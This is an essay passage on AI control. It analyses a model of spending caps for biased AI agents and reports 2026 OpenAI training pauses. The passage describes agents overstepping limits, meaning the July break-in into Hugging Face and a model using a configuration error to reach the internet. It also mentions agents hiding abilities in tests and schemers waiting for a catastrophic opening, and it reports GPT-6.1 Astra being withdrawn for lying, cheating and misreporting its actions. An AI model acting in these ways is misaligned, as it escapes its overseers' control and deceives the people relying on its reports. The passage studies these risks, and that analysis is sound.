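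Without any restriction, the agent always overspends by b, so the expected loss is the average of b². This equals μ² + σ², where μ is the average bias the developer expects and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how uncertain the developer is. The developer can limit the loss with a spending cap k. The cap stops some overspending but also prevents the agent from spending enough on the most expensive jobs. Averaged over all jobs, the expected loss is

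k × E[b²] − (2/3) × E[b³] + (1 − k)³ / 3,

where E means the average over the developer's beliefs about b. Setting the derivative with respect to k to zero gives (1 − k)² = E[b²], so the best cap is

k = 1 − √(μ² + σ²).

This holds as long as no possible bias is larger than the cap. Bergemann and colleagues also prove that the developer can't do better by offering the agent a choice between several sets of permitted actions. The next table applies their formulas to four invented cases. In cases with two possible biases, the two are equally likely.

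| Possible bias | Best cap | Loss without cap | Loss with cap | Value of the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 for certain | 0.80 | 0.040 | 0.029 | 0.011 |
| 0 or 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.080 | 0.044 | 0.036 |
| 0.3 for certain | 0.70 | 0.090 | 0.054 | 0.036 |
| 0.1 or 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.130 | 0.057 | 0.073 |

The average bias is 0.2 in both of the first two rows, but the cap is worth more than three times as much when the developer is uncertain. The cap slightly reduces the value of an agent with no bias, but it prevents much of the damage that an agent with a large bias would do. A developer who knows only the average bias will therefore undervalue the cap.

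Bergemann and colleagues describe average alignment and certainty about bias as substitutes in setting the cap, because the best cap depends only on the sum μ² + σ². But the two are complements in value, so improving one makes improving the other more worthwhile. In the table, replacing the uncertain bias with its average lowers the loss by 0.014 when the average is 0.2, but by only 0.003 when it is 0.3. This replacement is not the same as finding out the agent's exact bias in advance. Without a cap, it would lower the loss by 0.040 in both cases.

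Reducing uncertainty about the bias can slightly increase the loss. Under the best cap, the loss is 0.0747 if the bias is certain to be 0.4, but 0.0726 if it is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.5. This is because the cap already limits the damage from the larger bias, and the smaller bias does less harm.

Having a cap available also changes which training method the developer should prefer. In one of the paper's examples, methods that lower the average bias leave the developer less certain about how much bias remains. With no cap, the best method leaves an average bias of about 0.31 with a standard deviation of 0.11. With the best cap, the developer should accept a standard deviation of about 0.20 to lower the average to 0.28.

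Bergemann and colleagues then ask whether a developer can set different limits for different agents after testing their abilities. An agent can hide an ability in a test but can't fake one it lacks. If more capable agents are less biased, the developer can safely set looser limits for agents that show more ability. If more capable agents are more biased, they could get looser limits by pretending to be weaker, so the developer can do no better than give every agent the same limit.

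This model assumes a constant bias in one direction and losses that grow steadily with the size of the error. A schemer might instead spend exactly the right amount on every job until it had a chance to do something catastrophic, which a spending cap would not prevent. The formulas are therefore better evidence about how uncertainty affects the value of a restriction than about how tight a real restriction should be.

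### The pauses and the shelved model of 2026

A developer can give up a lot of usefulness for safety by stopping work or withholding a finished model. OpenAI did both in 2026. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI said on 18 August that its largest planned training run had stayed on hold while smaller runs continued, and that many Astra jobs had to wait until the company moved them to more secure systems. It acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. In September, OpenAI reported that it had restarted the largest run on 28 August.

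A second pause, which has also ended, began in September after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that training and internal use of its most advanced models resumed on 1 October. The models no longer have internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

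The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total, or 7% of a year. They would have delayed OpenAI's progress by that long if all of it had depended on the paused work. The actual delay was probably shorter, since some training continued during the August pause and staff could do other work. But these figures leave out the engineering work and the continuing overhead of monitoring.

OpenAI used part of the September pause to move the frontier. It tested its defences and repaired weaknesses it found, and the repairs will protect later training runs too. Waiting 11 days and then resuming under the old conditions would have taken the same time and gained almost nothing. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research separately reported other weaknesses in October. OpenAI told them it had fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but according to The Straits Times, the evaluators had not verified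 the fixes.

OpenAI also canceled GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. People expected it to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). OpenAI said the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what it had done (*OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, Bloomberg, 2026). Those faults can make a model unsafe even if it isn't scheming.

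Customers could still use GPT-6 Astra while OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1, so they lost only the difference between the two models, and only until OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. If GPT-6.2 is at least as good as GPT-6.1, customers waited between 17 and 47 days for the improvement, depending on when in October GPT-6.1 would have come out. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens, but it compares the new models with released ones, so how much customers missed remains unknown.

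It is also unclear which of Shlegeris's accounts best explains these decisions. A reasonable developer might have raised its estimate of the danger after the July break-in and sacrificed more usefulness for safety. A developer under public scrutiny might have done the same to reassure its critics. Competition, however, was a reason to sacrifice less usefulness. Bloomberg describes OpenAI and Anthropic as competing fiercely for business customers, and GPT-6.2 Astra came out days before Anthropic's planned stock market debut.
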